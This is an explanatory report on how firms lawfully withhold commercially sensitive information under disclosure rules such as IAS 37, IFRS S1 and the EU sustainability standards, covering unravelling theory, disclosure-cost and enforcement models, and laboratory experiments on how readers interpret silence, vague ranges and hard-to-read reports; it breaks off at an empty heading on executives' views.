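# Commercially sensitive omissions under mandatory disclosure rules, from company filings to AI safety reports

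## What firms leave out of required reports, and what the law permits

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish information or file it with an authority. Companies listed on a stock market must publish accounts, large companies in the European Union must publish sustainability reports, and a few American states now require safety documents from companies that develop advanced AI models. Firms often leave out details the rules cover, on the ground that competitors, customers or suppliers could use them. The law permits some of these commercially sensitive omissions, on conditions that vary considerably between regimes, and outsiders can rarely check whether the stated reason is the real one.

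The accounting standard IAS 37 shows what readers stand to lose when a company leaves details out. The IFRS Foundation publishes it, and companies in most countries outside the United States follow it. It covers provisions, which are liabilities whose size or timing is uncertain, such as a lawsuit the company expects to lose. For each class of provision, the company must report the balance at the start and end of the year and what it added, used and released in between. It must also describe the obligation, say when it expects to pay, and indicate what remains uncertain. Suppose a customer is suing a steelmaker over cracked plate. The steelmaker could report that it began the year with a provision of €40 million, added €12 million after an expert's opinion went against it, paid €5 million to settle part of the claim, and expects judgment next spring. These details are entity-specific information,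 meaning they would not fit another company's accounts.

The Austrian steelmaker voestalpine has told its readers that it was invoking the "safeguard clause" of IAS 37, which allows a company to withhold detail that "could seriously and adversely impact the company's interests". Almost any company could use the same sentence. Text like this, which addresses a required topic but contains no information specific to the firm, is called generic disclosure, or boilerplate.

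### Four ways of withholding

Generic wording is one of four ways to withhold, and they leave the reader in quite different positions.

A redaction leaves a visible mark, such as a black bar or a bracket in place of a number, so the reader knows that something is missing, where it was, and often roughly how long it was. American securities rules allow redactions in contracts that companies file. Silence leaves no mark, so if a report never mentions a dispute, the reader cannot tell whether the company is hiding one or has none. Generic wording is in some ways worse than silence, because readers can mistake it for the missing information.

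Aggregation differs from the other methods because everything the firm publishes is true. If the steelmaker faces five lawsuits and reports one total for all of them, neither the customer with the cracked plate nor the shareholders can work out what the company expects to pay in that case. Under IAS 37, a company may group warranties on different products into one class, but it may not mix ordinary warranties with sums at stake in legal proceedings. Other rules push firms to report totals rather than leave something out altogether. Aggregation can therefore be a way of withholding information or the standard remedy for withholding it, depending on how much detail is lost in the total.

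These categories blur in practice. A firm that omits a fact but says it has done so falls between silence and redaction. The more precisely it must describe the omission, the closer it comes to redaction, and the required precision is one of the main differences between the exemptions.

### How the exemptions work

Paragraph 92 of IAS 37, the clause that voestalpine invoked, is narrower than the company's paraphrase. It applies in "extremely rare cases", where disclosure would seriously prejudice the company's position in a dispute with other parties over the matter the provision covers. Typically, the concern is that the opponent in a lawsuit would learn how much the company expects to lose and hold out for at least that much. A company that uses the clause must still give the general nature of the dispute, state that it has withheld information, and explain why. Even a notice of omission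 can be boilerplate. The voestalpine sentence, taken by itself, refers to "the company's interests" instead of its position in a dispute, and names no dispute.

IFRS S1, a standard for reporting sustainability matters to investors, contains a newer exemption. When the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a sister body of the board that writes the accounting standards, published a draft in 2022, many companies objected to describing their business opportunities. They feared that competitors could reverse-engineer their strategy, according to the ISSB staff paper *General Sustainability-related Disclosures* (2023). The ISSB responded with an exemption that covers only opportunities. A company may omit information about an opportunity if it is not already public, if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to seriously harm the gains the company hopes for, and if no aggregated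 version would avoid that harm. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* adds that a general fear of weaker competitiveness is not reason enough.

The company must disclose each use of this exemption and have a specific reason for it, but it need not disclose the reason. The staff had recommended requiring companies to give the general reason for each omission, much as IAS 37 does. The board concluded that no company could explain itself usefully without revealing the secret. That is a fair point when the reason is itself the secret, as in "we are negotiating to buy a battery maker". But readers of an IFRS S1 report learn only that something is missing and cannot judge whether the omission is justified.

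A company also may not use the exemption for risks, a restriction critics have questioned. The FRC's *TAC Public Meeting June 2024 Paper 4* (2024), which staff at Britain's accounting regulator prepared for an advisory committee, gives the example of a supply-chain risk whose description would reveal a proprietary process. It also notes that the same fact can be both a risk and an opportunity. The staff still advised keeping the exemption as it was, partly because some firms would exploit a wider one.

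The European Union permits a wider range of omissions. Its *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limited mandatory sustainability reports to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and it listed four kinds of information they may omit. Only two are relevant here. The others, classified information and information that other laws protect or that bears on privacy or security, have little to do with competition.

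A company may omit information, "in exceptional cases", if publication would be seriously prejudicial to its commercial position. It must then meet four conditions:

- the reader can still form a fair and balanced view of the business, its principal risks and its principal impacts;
- the company has determined that it cannot publish the information in a harmless form, such as a total;
- the company discloses that it has used the exemption;
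- the company reconsiders the omission at every reporting date.

A company may also omit know-how, technological information and similar material that qualifies as a trade secret. Only the last two conditions apply to trade secrets, and the rule for them omits the phrase about exceptional cases. A company that could place the same fact under either heading therefore has a reason to call it a trade secret. Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* notes that the 2026 revision also made trade secrets a standalone ground for omission in the detailed reporting standards.

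Those detailed standards, the ESRS, are stricter than the directive on one point. Under EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026), a company must declare the exemption for each datapoint (a single item that the standards require) it omits. Readers can therefore see which items are missing, much as they can with a redaction. The standards also bar a company from justifying an omission on grounds of commercial prejudice by pointing to rivals outside the Union that do not have to report. They entered into force on 10 November 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*, and companies may use them for the 2026 financial year and must use them from 2027.

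The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) confirms that the exemptions extend to "anticipated financial effects", a company's estimates of how climate change and similar matters will affect its finances. These are among the figures investors most want. Frank Bold's *The EU Commission's revised ESRS*, an analysis of the draft, objected that companies could cite their commercial position to omit them permanently. The text does require companies to reassess such omissions every year, which should help somewhat, but they carry out the reassessment themselves.

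The European rules borrow their test from trade-secret law. The ISSB staff paper sets out its three parts. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The test has no threshold for how much harm publication would do, and it does not weigh secrecy against the reader's need to know. This makes sense because trade-secret law protects a firm against people who take or misuse its information, and a court examines the claim when the firm sues. Trade-secret law imposes no reporting duty, so a holder has nothing to declare. Legislators who use the definition in a reporting rule therefore have to add any duty to declare, as the European Union did.

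British company law requires less than any of the reporting rules above. According to the FRC paper, the Companies Act lets directors omit information if they believe disclosing it would seriously prejudice the company's interests, and it does not require them to disclose the omission.

| Rule | What a firm may omit | Who judges | What the firm must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAS 37, paragraph 92 | Details of a provision or similar item under dispute | The firm, subject to audit | The omission, the nature of the dispute and the reason |
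| IFRS S1 | Opportunities, never risks | The firm, by what it could "reasonably" expect | Each omission, without the reason |
| EU directive and ESRS | Commercially prejudicial information; trade secrets | The firm, subject to outside assurance | Each omitted datapoint, without the reason |
| UK Companies Act | Seriously prejudicial information | The directors, by their own opinion | Nothing |
| Trade-secret law | No reporting duty of its own | The holder, and a court if there is a lawsuit | Nothing |

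Under these rules, no authority routinely receives the full text. An auditor or assurance provider may see what the company left out, and a regulator that opens an inquiry may be able to demand it. In chemical regulation, by contrast, the authority often receives the trade secret and keeps it from the public.

Standard-setters can also refuse an exemption for competitive harm. IFRS 8, the accounting standard on results by line of business, has none, although companies said that rivals would profit from the figures. The accounting board reasoned that an exemption would allow broad non-compliance and that most competitors had other detailed sources anyway (Better Regulation, *Lack of a competitive harm exemption*, 2020). It also rejected a proposal to let companies withhold information if they gave reasons. For IFRS 7, on financial instruments, however, the same board accepted a similar objection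 and dropped a proposed requirement because the information was commercially sensitive.

### Three explanations

Whether the complaint is credible depends on why firms withhold information. There are three competing explanations, and more than one can apply to the same firm.

Firms explain these omissions by proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers when others use what it disclosed. A competitor may copy a process, a customer who sees the margin may bargain harder, and a supplier may learn how dependent the firm is. The legal scholar Georgiev, in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, calls these interfirm costs and observes that for society they are largely transfers, because the competitor or customer gains what the disclosing firm loses. A sincere claim of competitive harm can therefore be a weak argument for an exemption. If proprietary cost explains the omissions, the firms that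 withhold most should be those with close rivals, valuable know-how or powerful customers. They should withhold what others can act on, such as prices, customer names, technical methods and plans. They should hide good news as readily as bad, perhaps more readily, since a very profitable niche attracts entrants. They should also stop withholding information once it is stale or public.

Economists describe managers as agents of the owners, with interests of their own. In the agency explanation, managers withhold information to escape scrutiny of poor performance or conduct, whatever reason they give. If so, firms would withhold the most when results are weak, when managers have behaved badly, and when owners or boards supervise them loosely. Most of the missing items would be bad news, including bad news that no competitor could use. A change in supervision would alter what a firm publishes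 even if its market stayed the same.

Even without a rival to fear or a manager with something to hide, firms may disclose little of substance because the rules are loose and their lawyers are cautious. Many duties apply only to "material" information, roughly what a reasonable investor would consider important, and firms have to guess what that covers. Georgiev argues that firms make many of these decisions by weighing the costs of disclosure against the risk of liability, then present them as judgments of materiality. A lawyer who drafts under such a rule will avoid any precise statement that a plaintiff could later quote, and will add general warnings, which take almost no effort to add. If this explanation is right, generic wording should be more common than silence, firms that face similar legal risks should write similar text whatever their performance, and firms should become more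 specific when the rule lists exactly what they must report. Georgiev cites a figure that fits this explanation. After the American securities regulator changed its rules on risk descriptions in 2020, expressly to shorten the descriptions, 79% of companies increased the number of pages. Fear of lawsuits could explain the increase, but so could the pandemic, which gave companies more risks to describe.

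The three are hard to separate from outside, mainly because one fact can trigger all of them. If the invented steelmaker publishes its €47 million provision, the customer's lawyers learn what it expects to pay, which hurts the company. Shareholders also learn how badly someone managed quality control, and the company's own counsel will worry that a judge could read the figure as an admission. If the company leaves the figure out of its accounts, readers see the same gap whichever reason it had.

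The exemptions make matters worse because they cover only some motives. A firm may withhold information by claiming serious prejudice or a trade secret, but no rule lets it do so because the information is embarrassing. A manager who wants to hide a failure therefore has a strong incentive to cite the same grounds as one who is protecting an invention. Under IFRS S1 and the European rules, neither has to publish reasoning that a reader could test.

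In defending its decision to exempt opportunities but not risks, the ISSB noted that many companies already report opportunities voluntarily, whereas it typically takes a requirement to get risks reported in a comparable and neutral way. If proprietary cost alone explained what firms withhold, we would expect something closer to the reverse, with firms guarding their plans and talking fairly freely about hazards their competitors share. The observation favours the agency explanation, or perhaps legal caution. But it is a standard-setter's impression, and the opportunities companies volunteer may be the ones too vague to help a rival.

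Even good data on which firms withhold information would not easily show why they do it, because the suspected causes tend to occur together. A firm losing business to a strong competitor has secrets worth protecting, results its managers would rather not discuss, and shareholders who may sue.

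## Theory: when withholding pays

In a model, economists can remove the reasons for withholding information one at a time, which they can't do with real company accounts. With all of them removed, a firm has information investors want, loses nothing by disclosing it, and has no legal duty to do so. Two papers from 1981 showed that such a firm discloses everything. Much of the later theory concerns why real firms withhold information.

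### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the result with a monopolist who sells boxes of up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller cannot get away with a false label, but may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller who foresees this prints the exact number.

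Share prices work the same way. Suppose firms' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and their managers want the highest share price they can get today. If no firm discloses its value, investors pay the average, 50, so every firm worth more than 50 gains by proving its value. Once those firms have disclosed, investors know that the rest are worth between 0 and 50 and pay 25 for them, so every firm worth more than 25 discloses too. The price of a silent firm falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a firm worth nothing has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling.

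Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, part of a Stanford course, proves that the process cannot stop early. If investors price silent firms at P, firms worth more than P speak, so the silent ones are all worth P or less. Investors pay the average value of the silent firms, which is below P because some of them are worth less than P. So no price above the bottom of the range can last.

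Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a model that also covers vague statements. A salesman may be as precise or as vague as he likes, but he may not lie. Because he can always tell the exact truth, he never earns less than he would under full disclosure. Buyers who understand his motives are right on average, so some salesmen could earn more than this only if others earned less. Since none earns less, every salesman earns what he would have earned under full disclosure.

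The result needs several assumptions:

- The firm has the information, and readers know that it does.
- Whatever the firm says is true, though it may be vague.
- Speaking costs nothing, whether in preparation, in checking or in harm from competitors.
- Readers understand what they read and assume the worst about what is missing.
- The firm wants only a higher valuation, and everyone agrees on which news is good.

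If all these conditions hold, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* identifies this as a key result of the early models, and traces it to the assumption that all customers understand what a firm could tell them. If only a few customers understand, a firm with good news gains little by disclosing it, and other firms face less pressure to disclose. Experiments can test whether real readers distrust silence as much as the theory requires.

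Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If a salesman has twenty facts and the buyer has time for five, the salesman reports the five most favourable, and the buyer assumes the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five. The buyer learns much less than he would from hearing all twenty, but he is not fooled.

### A fixed cost of disclosure

The accounting theorist Verrecchia dropped the assumption that speaking is free. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises, a manager learns the firm's value and publishes it only above a threshold, and the cost of disclosure is what keeps that threshold from unravelling. The cost may be an auditor's fee or a proprietary cost. Smith's version of the model finds the threshold T by looking for the firm that does not care whether it speaks:

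T − c = the average value of all firms below T

The left side is the firm's value after it discloses and pays the cost c. The right side is what investors pay for a silent firm. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c and firms worth less than twice the cost of disclosure stay silent.

With a disclosure cost of 10, the cut-off is 20, and investors pay 10 for a silent firm. A firm worth 18 is undervalued at that price, but disclosing would leave it with only 8, so it stays silent. A firm worth 3 also gets 10, which is more than it is worth. With a cost of 25, the cut-off rises to 50, half of all firms are silent, and investors pay 25 for each of them. At a cost of 50, no firm discloses.

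In this example, disclosure has the same real cost for every firm, and no manager is hiding misconduct. The firms with the worst news still stay silent, because a firm worth 90 gains enough by standing out to justify the cost, while a firm worth 15 does not. Evidence that firms with bad news withhold more therefore doesn't refute their claim of competitive harm, since both the proprietary-cost explanation and the agency explanation predict it.

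The model also shows why firms might want to be prevented from disclosing. With a disclosure cost of 10, four firms in five disclose and lose 10 each, so the average firm is worth 42 instead of 50. Before learning their values, all the firms would have preferred a binding promise that none of them would disclose. Smith calls this a deadweight loss for the firm, though not necessarily for society if the cost is proprietary.

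### Doubt about what the firm knows

Managers also withhold information that no competitor could use, and a cost imposed by competitors cannot explain that. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives the example of an earnings forecast, which moves the share price when published but does not change future earnings. Dye explained such withholding by dropping the assumption that investors know the manager is informed. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). A manager with nothing to report cannot prove it, so investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager knows nothing or is withholding bad news.

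Suppose that firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 75% of firms know their value, and disclosure is free. The cut-off below which informed firms stay silent is then about 33. Among 100 firms, the 25 that don't know their value are worth 50 on average. Another 25 know they are worth less than 33 and are withholding it, and their average value is about 17. The 50 silent firms are therefore worth about 33 on average. An informed firm worth exactly 33 is valued the same whether it discloses or stays silent, so the cut-off holds.

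If p is the share of ignorant firms, the cut-off in this example is 100 × √p / (1 + √p). Even if only 1% of firms are ignorant, informed firms worth less than about 9 can stay silent, because investors cannot tell them from the ignorant ones. Investors also mark down the ignorant firms, because they suspect them of withholding bad news.

This doubt matters more under some reporting rules than others. Smith observes that in many settings managers plainly have the information. Companies know what their redacted contracts say, and they know the profit of each line of business from their internal accounts. Disclosure costs are then the more likely reason for withholding. A declaration of omission also reduces this doubt. Readers can usually tell from the European declarations that there was something to leave out, whereas under the British rule a company with an embarrassing fact can look like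 one with nothing to report.

In both models, bad news means news that is worse than investors expected, so a firm that everyone knows to be weak has no special reason to stay silent. If values in the fixed-cost example ran from 100 to 200, the cut-off would move from 20 to 120, and a fifth of firms would still stay silent. Smith uses the same property of Dye's model to criticise studies that expect profitable firms to disclose more. If investors already know which firms are profitable, the theory gives no reason to expect this. A finding that visibly struggling firms withhold more would therefore need another explanation, such as managers who fear for their jobs or rivals who are unusually dangerous to a weak firm.

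### When the benefit and the cost rise together

Each model so far has had one obstacle to disclosure. In practice, the firms with the most information to disclose often also stand to lose the most by disclosing it. A company building a very large factory probably has a good forecast of what the factory will earn, which its rivals would very much like to see. A company that sells mainly to one big customer is in a similar position.

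Combining the two models shows what happens. Let project size determine both the chance that the manager knows the firm's value and the cost of revealing it, with values still spread evenly from 0 to 100:

| Project | Chance that the manager knows | Cost of disclosure | Share of firms that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 10 | 9% |
| Medium | 60% | 30 | 16% |
| Large | 90% | 45 | 8% |

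When projects are small, few managers have anything to disclose. As projects grow, more managers know something, investors become more suspicious of silence, and disclosure rises. Eventually the cost of disclosing outweighs the effect of that suspicion, and disclosure falls again. The exact numbers depend on the assumed rates, but disclosure also rises and then falls under many other assumptions.

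This makes it hard to test the proprietary-cost explanation by checking whether disclosure falls as secrets become more valuable. Disclosure would rise with the value of the secrets in a sample of mostly small projects and fall in a sample of large ones, while a straight line fitted to all the projects might show no relationship. Firms could have the same motives in all three cases.

### Who the competitor is

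Assuming a fixed cost also oversimplifies competition. Smith thinks the assumption fits best when disclosure helps a competitor directly, as when a firm reveals technical details that a rival can use in its own development. The harm from publishing sales or profits depends on how competitors respond, which differs for good and bad news.

Smith's main distinction is whether a firm's good news is also good news for its competitors. Suppose a steelmaker has found a cheaper way to roll plate. If it can announce this without giving away the method, it has two reasons to do so, since investors will be impressed and rivals, expecting tougher competition, may cut back. If it instead discovers that demand for plate is booming, announcing this still raises its share price but also leads rivals to expand, so only this second kind of good news carries a proprietary cost.

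A monopolist has to worry about new companies entering its market. In a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton, which Smith's lecture describes, one outside company decides whether to enter, and the incumbent has either good or bad news. If the market already looks attractive or entry is cheap, the outsider will probably enter anyway. Since silence won't keep it out, the incumbent considers its investors instead, and all the news comes out. If the market looks poor or entry is expensive, the outsider's decision depends on what the incumbent reveals, and some or all of the news stays hidden. So firms in easily entered markets, which can most plausibly complain of competition, may disclose the most.

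Wagenhofer's model, also from 1990, covers any opponent that is more likely to do harm when the news is good, such as an entrant, a union or a regulator. In some of the outcomes Smith reports, the firm publishes only middling news. It hides very good news to avoid provoking the opponent, and bad news because silence makes it look better to investors. This pattern could help distinguish between the explanations, because a manager who only wants to escape blame has no reason to hide excellent results.

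Competition between firms already in the market is messier. Darrough's 1993 model has two producers, each of which decides before learning anything whether it will share its news with the other. The answer depends on what the news is about and on how the firms compete:

| | Firms set quantities | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| News about market demand | Stay silent: a rival who hears of strong demand produces more | Disclose: a rival who hears of strong demand raises its price |
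| News about the firm's own costs | Disclose: a rival who hears of low costs produces less | Stay silent: a rival who hears of low costs cuts its price |

A company's profit from one line of business reflects both demand and costs, so this model does not predict whether the company would be better off withholding that figure. Smith concludes that predictions from such models are very sensitive to their assumptions and hard to test. This can excuse the proprietary-cost explanation when a prediction fails, but it also weakens the explanation. If some version of it fits almost any pattern of withholding, evidence that fits the explanation does little to support it.

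When two firms compete by setting quantities and their products are different enough, both would profit if both shared their information about demand, because each gains more from the other's information than it loses by revealing its own. But neither will share alone. A rule that bound both could therefore leave each better off, although each would object to being the only one required to report. This gives some support to companies that complain about unregulated foreign rivals, which can learn from European reports without disclosing anything in return. The European standards do not accept this argument as grounds for omission.

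### What a mandate fixes

In all these models, firms can choose whether to disclose information. Most reporting duties require firms to address a given topic but still let them choose how precise to be.

Milgrom defines a report as any set of possibilities that includes the truth, so a firm whose value is 37 can report "our value is 37" or "our value is somewhere between 0 and 100". Both satisfy a rule that only requires firms to report on their value. Similarly, the steelmaker with the cracked plate can meet a duty to describe its legal risks by writing, truthfully, that it is party to legal proceedings whose outcome is uncertain, from which neither the customer's lawyers nor the shareholders learn anything useful.

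A disclosure mandate leaves the obstacles to unravelling in place, so firms can still withhold information by being vague. Without those obstacles, vagueness should fail just as silence does, because Grossman's buyers read "at least six" as six. If precision costs 10, however, firms worth more than 20 report precisely and the rest use the generic sentence. The cut-off is the same as it was without the mandate, but it now separates specific reports from boilerplate instead of disclosure from silence, and every firm complies with the law.

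Legal caution looks like an innocent alternative to the agency explanation, but it makes the problem worse by giving cover to managers who are hiding bad news. Suppose that lawyers at a quarter of firms insist on generic wording whatever the news. Those firms then take the place of the ignorant firms in Dye's model, and Smith notes that the same mathematics covers managers who do not care about the share price. With the same numbers as before, the other firms use generic wording whenever they are worth less than about 33, even if precision is free, and half of all generic reports come from firms with something to hide. Readers therefore cannot conclude from boilerplate alone that a firm is hiding bad news, because many honest firms use it too.

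Vagueness also protects a firm from challenge, because a law against false statements can be enforced only against statements precise enough to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check that claim because it is not detailed enough, whereas anyone can check the weight of a diamond.

### How required and voluntary disclosure interact

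Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, argues that a firm's required reports also play a crucial part in determining what it discloses voluntarily, and illustrates this with the choice between totals and detailed breakdowns. In Einhorn's model, the required and voluntary information are correlated, so readers who have seen one already know something about the other.

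The fixed-cost example shows how this can backfire. With a cost of 10, firms worth more than 20 publish their exact value. Suppose a new rule makes every firm state, for free, whether it is worth more or less than 50. Nothing changes in the lower half. In the upper half, investors now know that a firm that withholds its exact value is worth at least 50, so firms worth between 50 and 70 stop publishing theirs. The share of firms that withhold their exact value doubles from 20% to 40%. Investors know less than they did without the rule, although firms save some disclosure costs. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves more generally that when disclosure is costly, better information from elsewhere can leave the reader worse off.

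A mandate can instead increase voluntary disclosure if it removes doubt about what firms know. In the example with 75% informed firms, suppose a rule made each firm state truthfully whether it knew its value. Informed firms could no longer pass as uninformed by staying silent, so the cut-off would fall from 33 to zero and they would disclose their values voluntarily. This suggests that a regulator who cannot require firms to publish a test's results might still increase disclosure considerably by requiring them to say whether they ran the test, at least where publishing the results costs little.

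*Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, by Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, concludes that the best mandate would force firms to disclose bad news below a threshold and leave them to volunteer good news above a higher one. Forcing the worst firms to disclose raises the average value of those that stay silent, so good firms need not spend as much to distinguish themselves. IFRS S1 is roughly similar, since it lets companies withhold information about opportunities but never about risks. The similarity is limited, though, because a risk that every firm in an industry shares is not bad news about any one of them.

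### Penalties and audits

Even a precise rule needs enforcement. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, model a rule that requires firms to disclose their value if it is below a set level. Some firms don't know their value, as in Dye's model. An authority catches some of the firms that break the rule, most often those with the most to hide. These firms must publish their true value and pay a penalty proportional to the amount investors overpaid.

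The worst firms comply because the authority would probably catch them, the best disclose voluntarily, and those in the middle stay silent, some lawfully and some not. In one example, firms are worth between 0 and 100, and disclosure is compulsory below 30. If the authority would catch a worthless firm 75% of the time and the penalty equals the overpayment, informed firms worth less than 10 comply and those worth between 10 and 30 break the rule. Raising the chance of detection by a third moves the compliance threshold from 10 to 15, while raising the penalty by a third moves it only to about 13. Detection has the larger effect because a firm that is caught loses its inflated price as well as paying the penalty.

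In this model, stronger enforcement leads more bad firms to comply. Investors then think better of the firms that stay silent, so fewer good firms disclose. Franke and Simons find that the total number of firms that disclose falls, but share prices are closer to their true values on average. Counting disclosures would therefore be a poor way to judge a regulator.

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that larger damages for buyers lead to less disclosure over a wide range of cases. In the model, a seller has a duty to disclose, and if an investigator later finds that the seller hid something, the buyer receives a multiple of the overpayment. Because buyers know they may collect damages, they pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, and the higher price leads more sellers to stay silent. The threat of damages does not offset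 this, because Dye mostly assumes that the expected payment is smaller than the seller's gain from hiding the news. In Franke and Simons' model, by contrast, the worst firms comply because their expected loss is larger than the gain. Penalties below that level may have no effect or may reduce disclosure.

The models also assume that an investigator can recognise a violation. Milgrom's result requires an extreme version of this assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Checking that each sentence is true would not catch a firm that leaves sentences out. An audit comes closer to verifying completeness if the rule lists what a complete report contains. For example, an auditor can see whether the steelmaker has published the opening and closing balances of its provision. But if the rule requires only a description of legal risks, the steelmaker can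 pass the audit with the generic sentence about uncertain proceedings and avoid the penalty, however large.

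## Experiments and surveys: how people withhold and how readers take silence

Unravelling depends on readers who assume the worst about silence. Economists have tested whether people do this, usually with a laboratory game for two players. The sender sees a secret number and decides what to tell the receiver about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. Senders may not lie, disclosure costs them nothing, and no rival could use the number, so anyone who withholds it must have a reason other than competition.

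### Silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a game in which a sender who knows a number can either disclose it or say nothing. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. A later paper, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, attributes this to receivers partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and whether the sender speaks. Jin, Luca and Martin had noted in *Complex Disclosure* (2018) that play converges on full disclosure when players learn the outcome after every round, and that this feedback is crucial.

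Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, ran a similar game in Munich with 78 people and numbers from 0 to 5. Each person played 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time, and learned the true number after every round. Senders disclosed the number only 51.5% of the time. They almost never disclosed a 0 or a 1, disclosed a 2 in 40% of cases, and disclosed a 3, 4 or 5 more than 80% of the time.

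Receivers who got no message guessed about 1.7 on average, while the true average was 1.25. Many of them guessed about 1, close to the true average, but many others guessed 2.5, the middle of the whole scale, as if they had learned nothing from the silence.

Receivers' guesses after silence averaged 1.7, so staying silent helped senders with a 1 and hurt senders with a 2. Senders seem to have learned this, because they disclosed 21% of the 2s in the first five rounds and 67% in the last five. Receivers improved too, lowering their average guess after silence from 1.9 to about 1.35, but even in the last rounds they still guessed too high.

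Investors rarely get feedback this good. Someone who buys shares in a steelmaker that has kept quiet about a lawsuit may wait years for the judgment, and even then may not learn what the company knew when it published its accounts. However, share prices depend on many competing buyers, not one person's guess. Deversi and colleagues cite three experiments, published between 1989 and 2003, in which several receivers took part in an auction. Those experiments reached full unravelling after enough repetitions, although people's behaviour in the auctions could have other explanations.

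### Vague answers

A college that ranks tenth in the country will probably call itself a top-ten college. Deversi and colleagues use this example to introduce the second half of their experiment, which is closer to generic disclosure. Another 80 people played the same game, except that senders could name any range that contained the true number.

Suppose the number is 3 and the sender reports "3 to 5". A receiver who reasons like Grossman's apple buyers assumes the worst and guesses 3. A naive receiver guesses 4, the middle of the range. So the range serves the sender at least as well as the exact number, and better if the receiver is naive. Silence is riskier for this sender, because a suspicious receiver will guess well below 3.

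Most senders found this strategy. The most common message from senders with a 3 or a 4 was a range from the true number up to 5, and senders with a 2 adopted it after the first five rounds. Senders with a 1 more often said nothing. Overall, the share of senders who disclosed something rose from 51.5% to 75%, which a regulator who counted responses would have considered an improvement.

The effect of withholding an exact number depended on the reader. All receivers interpreted exact numbers correctly. When the message was vague or missing, they guessed on average that the number was a quarter of the way up the possible range, when it was actually 13% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classify 57% of receivers as sophisticated. The remaining 43% include anyone who guessed the midpoint in at least 15% of the rounds without an exact number, so vagueness misled some of them only occasionally.

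When senders had to be exact or silent, naive receivers' average error was about 0.25 smaller than with vague messages. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement across all receivers was only 0.06, which was not significant either. It grew to 0.16 and became significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70% of pairings in which the sender behaved as their theory predicts. They chose this restriction after seeing the data, and defend it by arguing that firms have more experience and more at stake than laboratory subjects. That is plausible, but the case for requiring precision is still stronger for naive readers than for readers in general.

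They advise legislators who make disclosure compulsory to require precise language too. They concede that vagueness is sometimes honest, since a steelmaker that has no idea how a lawsuit will end would mislead readers by printing an exact figure.

Ranges are also an imperfect match for boilerplate. "3 to 5" at least rules out a 0, whereas a generic sentence is equivalent to "0 to 5", which the experiment did not allow as a message. A sender who wanted to reveal so little had to stay silent, and the receiver then saw a notice that no message had come. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people trust a generic sentence more than silence.

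### Complete answers that are hard to read

In both of those games, senders could withhold the exact number. The *Complex Disclosure* experiment is closer to a reporting duty, because every sender had to report the exact number and could choose only how hard it was to read. The sender picked a report length from 1 to 20, and a computer generated that many positive and negative whole numbers that added up to the secret number. A 3 could appear as "3" or as a table of twenty numbers that sum to 3. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds each, with secret numbers from 1 to 10 and feedback after every round.

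More than 72% of senders with a 1 or a 2 chose reports of at least 15 numbers, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or a 10 chose five or fewer. If everyone reasoned as in the unravelling argument, only senders with a 1 would use long reports, and receivers would read any long report as a 1. But receivers overestimated a 1 by about 1.2 on average and a 2 by about 0.9, so long reports paid off for senders with low numbers. Senders with a 1 would have earned more by using them even more often. Despite feedback, senders with low numbers were still using reports of more than ten numbers on average in the last ten rounds.

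The receivers were at least partly aware of what senders were doing. When the experimenters asked them afterwards what number typically lay behind the longest reports, they answered 2.5 on average. The true average was 3.6, so they were too suspicious in the abstract. Yet during the game, with a table in front of them, they had guessed 4.2.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They gave 160 of the subjects a test with four sums of twenty numbers each. About 34% got all four right, and 42% thought they had. A receiver who is too confident in an unreliable sum will rely on it too much and give too little weight to the table's length as a warning. But the paper's statistical model fits the guesses whether receivers are overconfident or naive about senders' motives. The evidence against naivety comes from the questions about beliefs, which subjects answered after 30 rounds of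 practice and with no reward for accuracy.

If overconfidence is the cause, telling readers to distrust complicated reports would do little good, since they already do. An audit would not help much either, because every report in the game was true and complete. Real reports are harder to judge because some businesses are complicated and need long explanations, whereas Jin and colleagues designed their game so that senders could always give a single figure.

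### What executives say about their own silence

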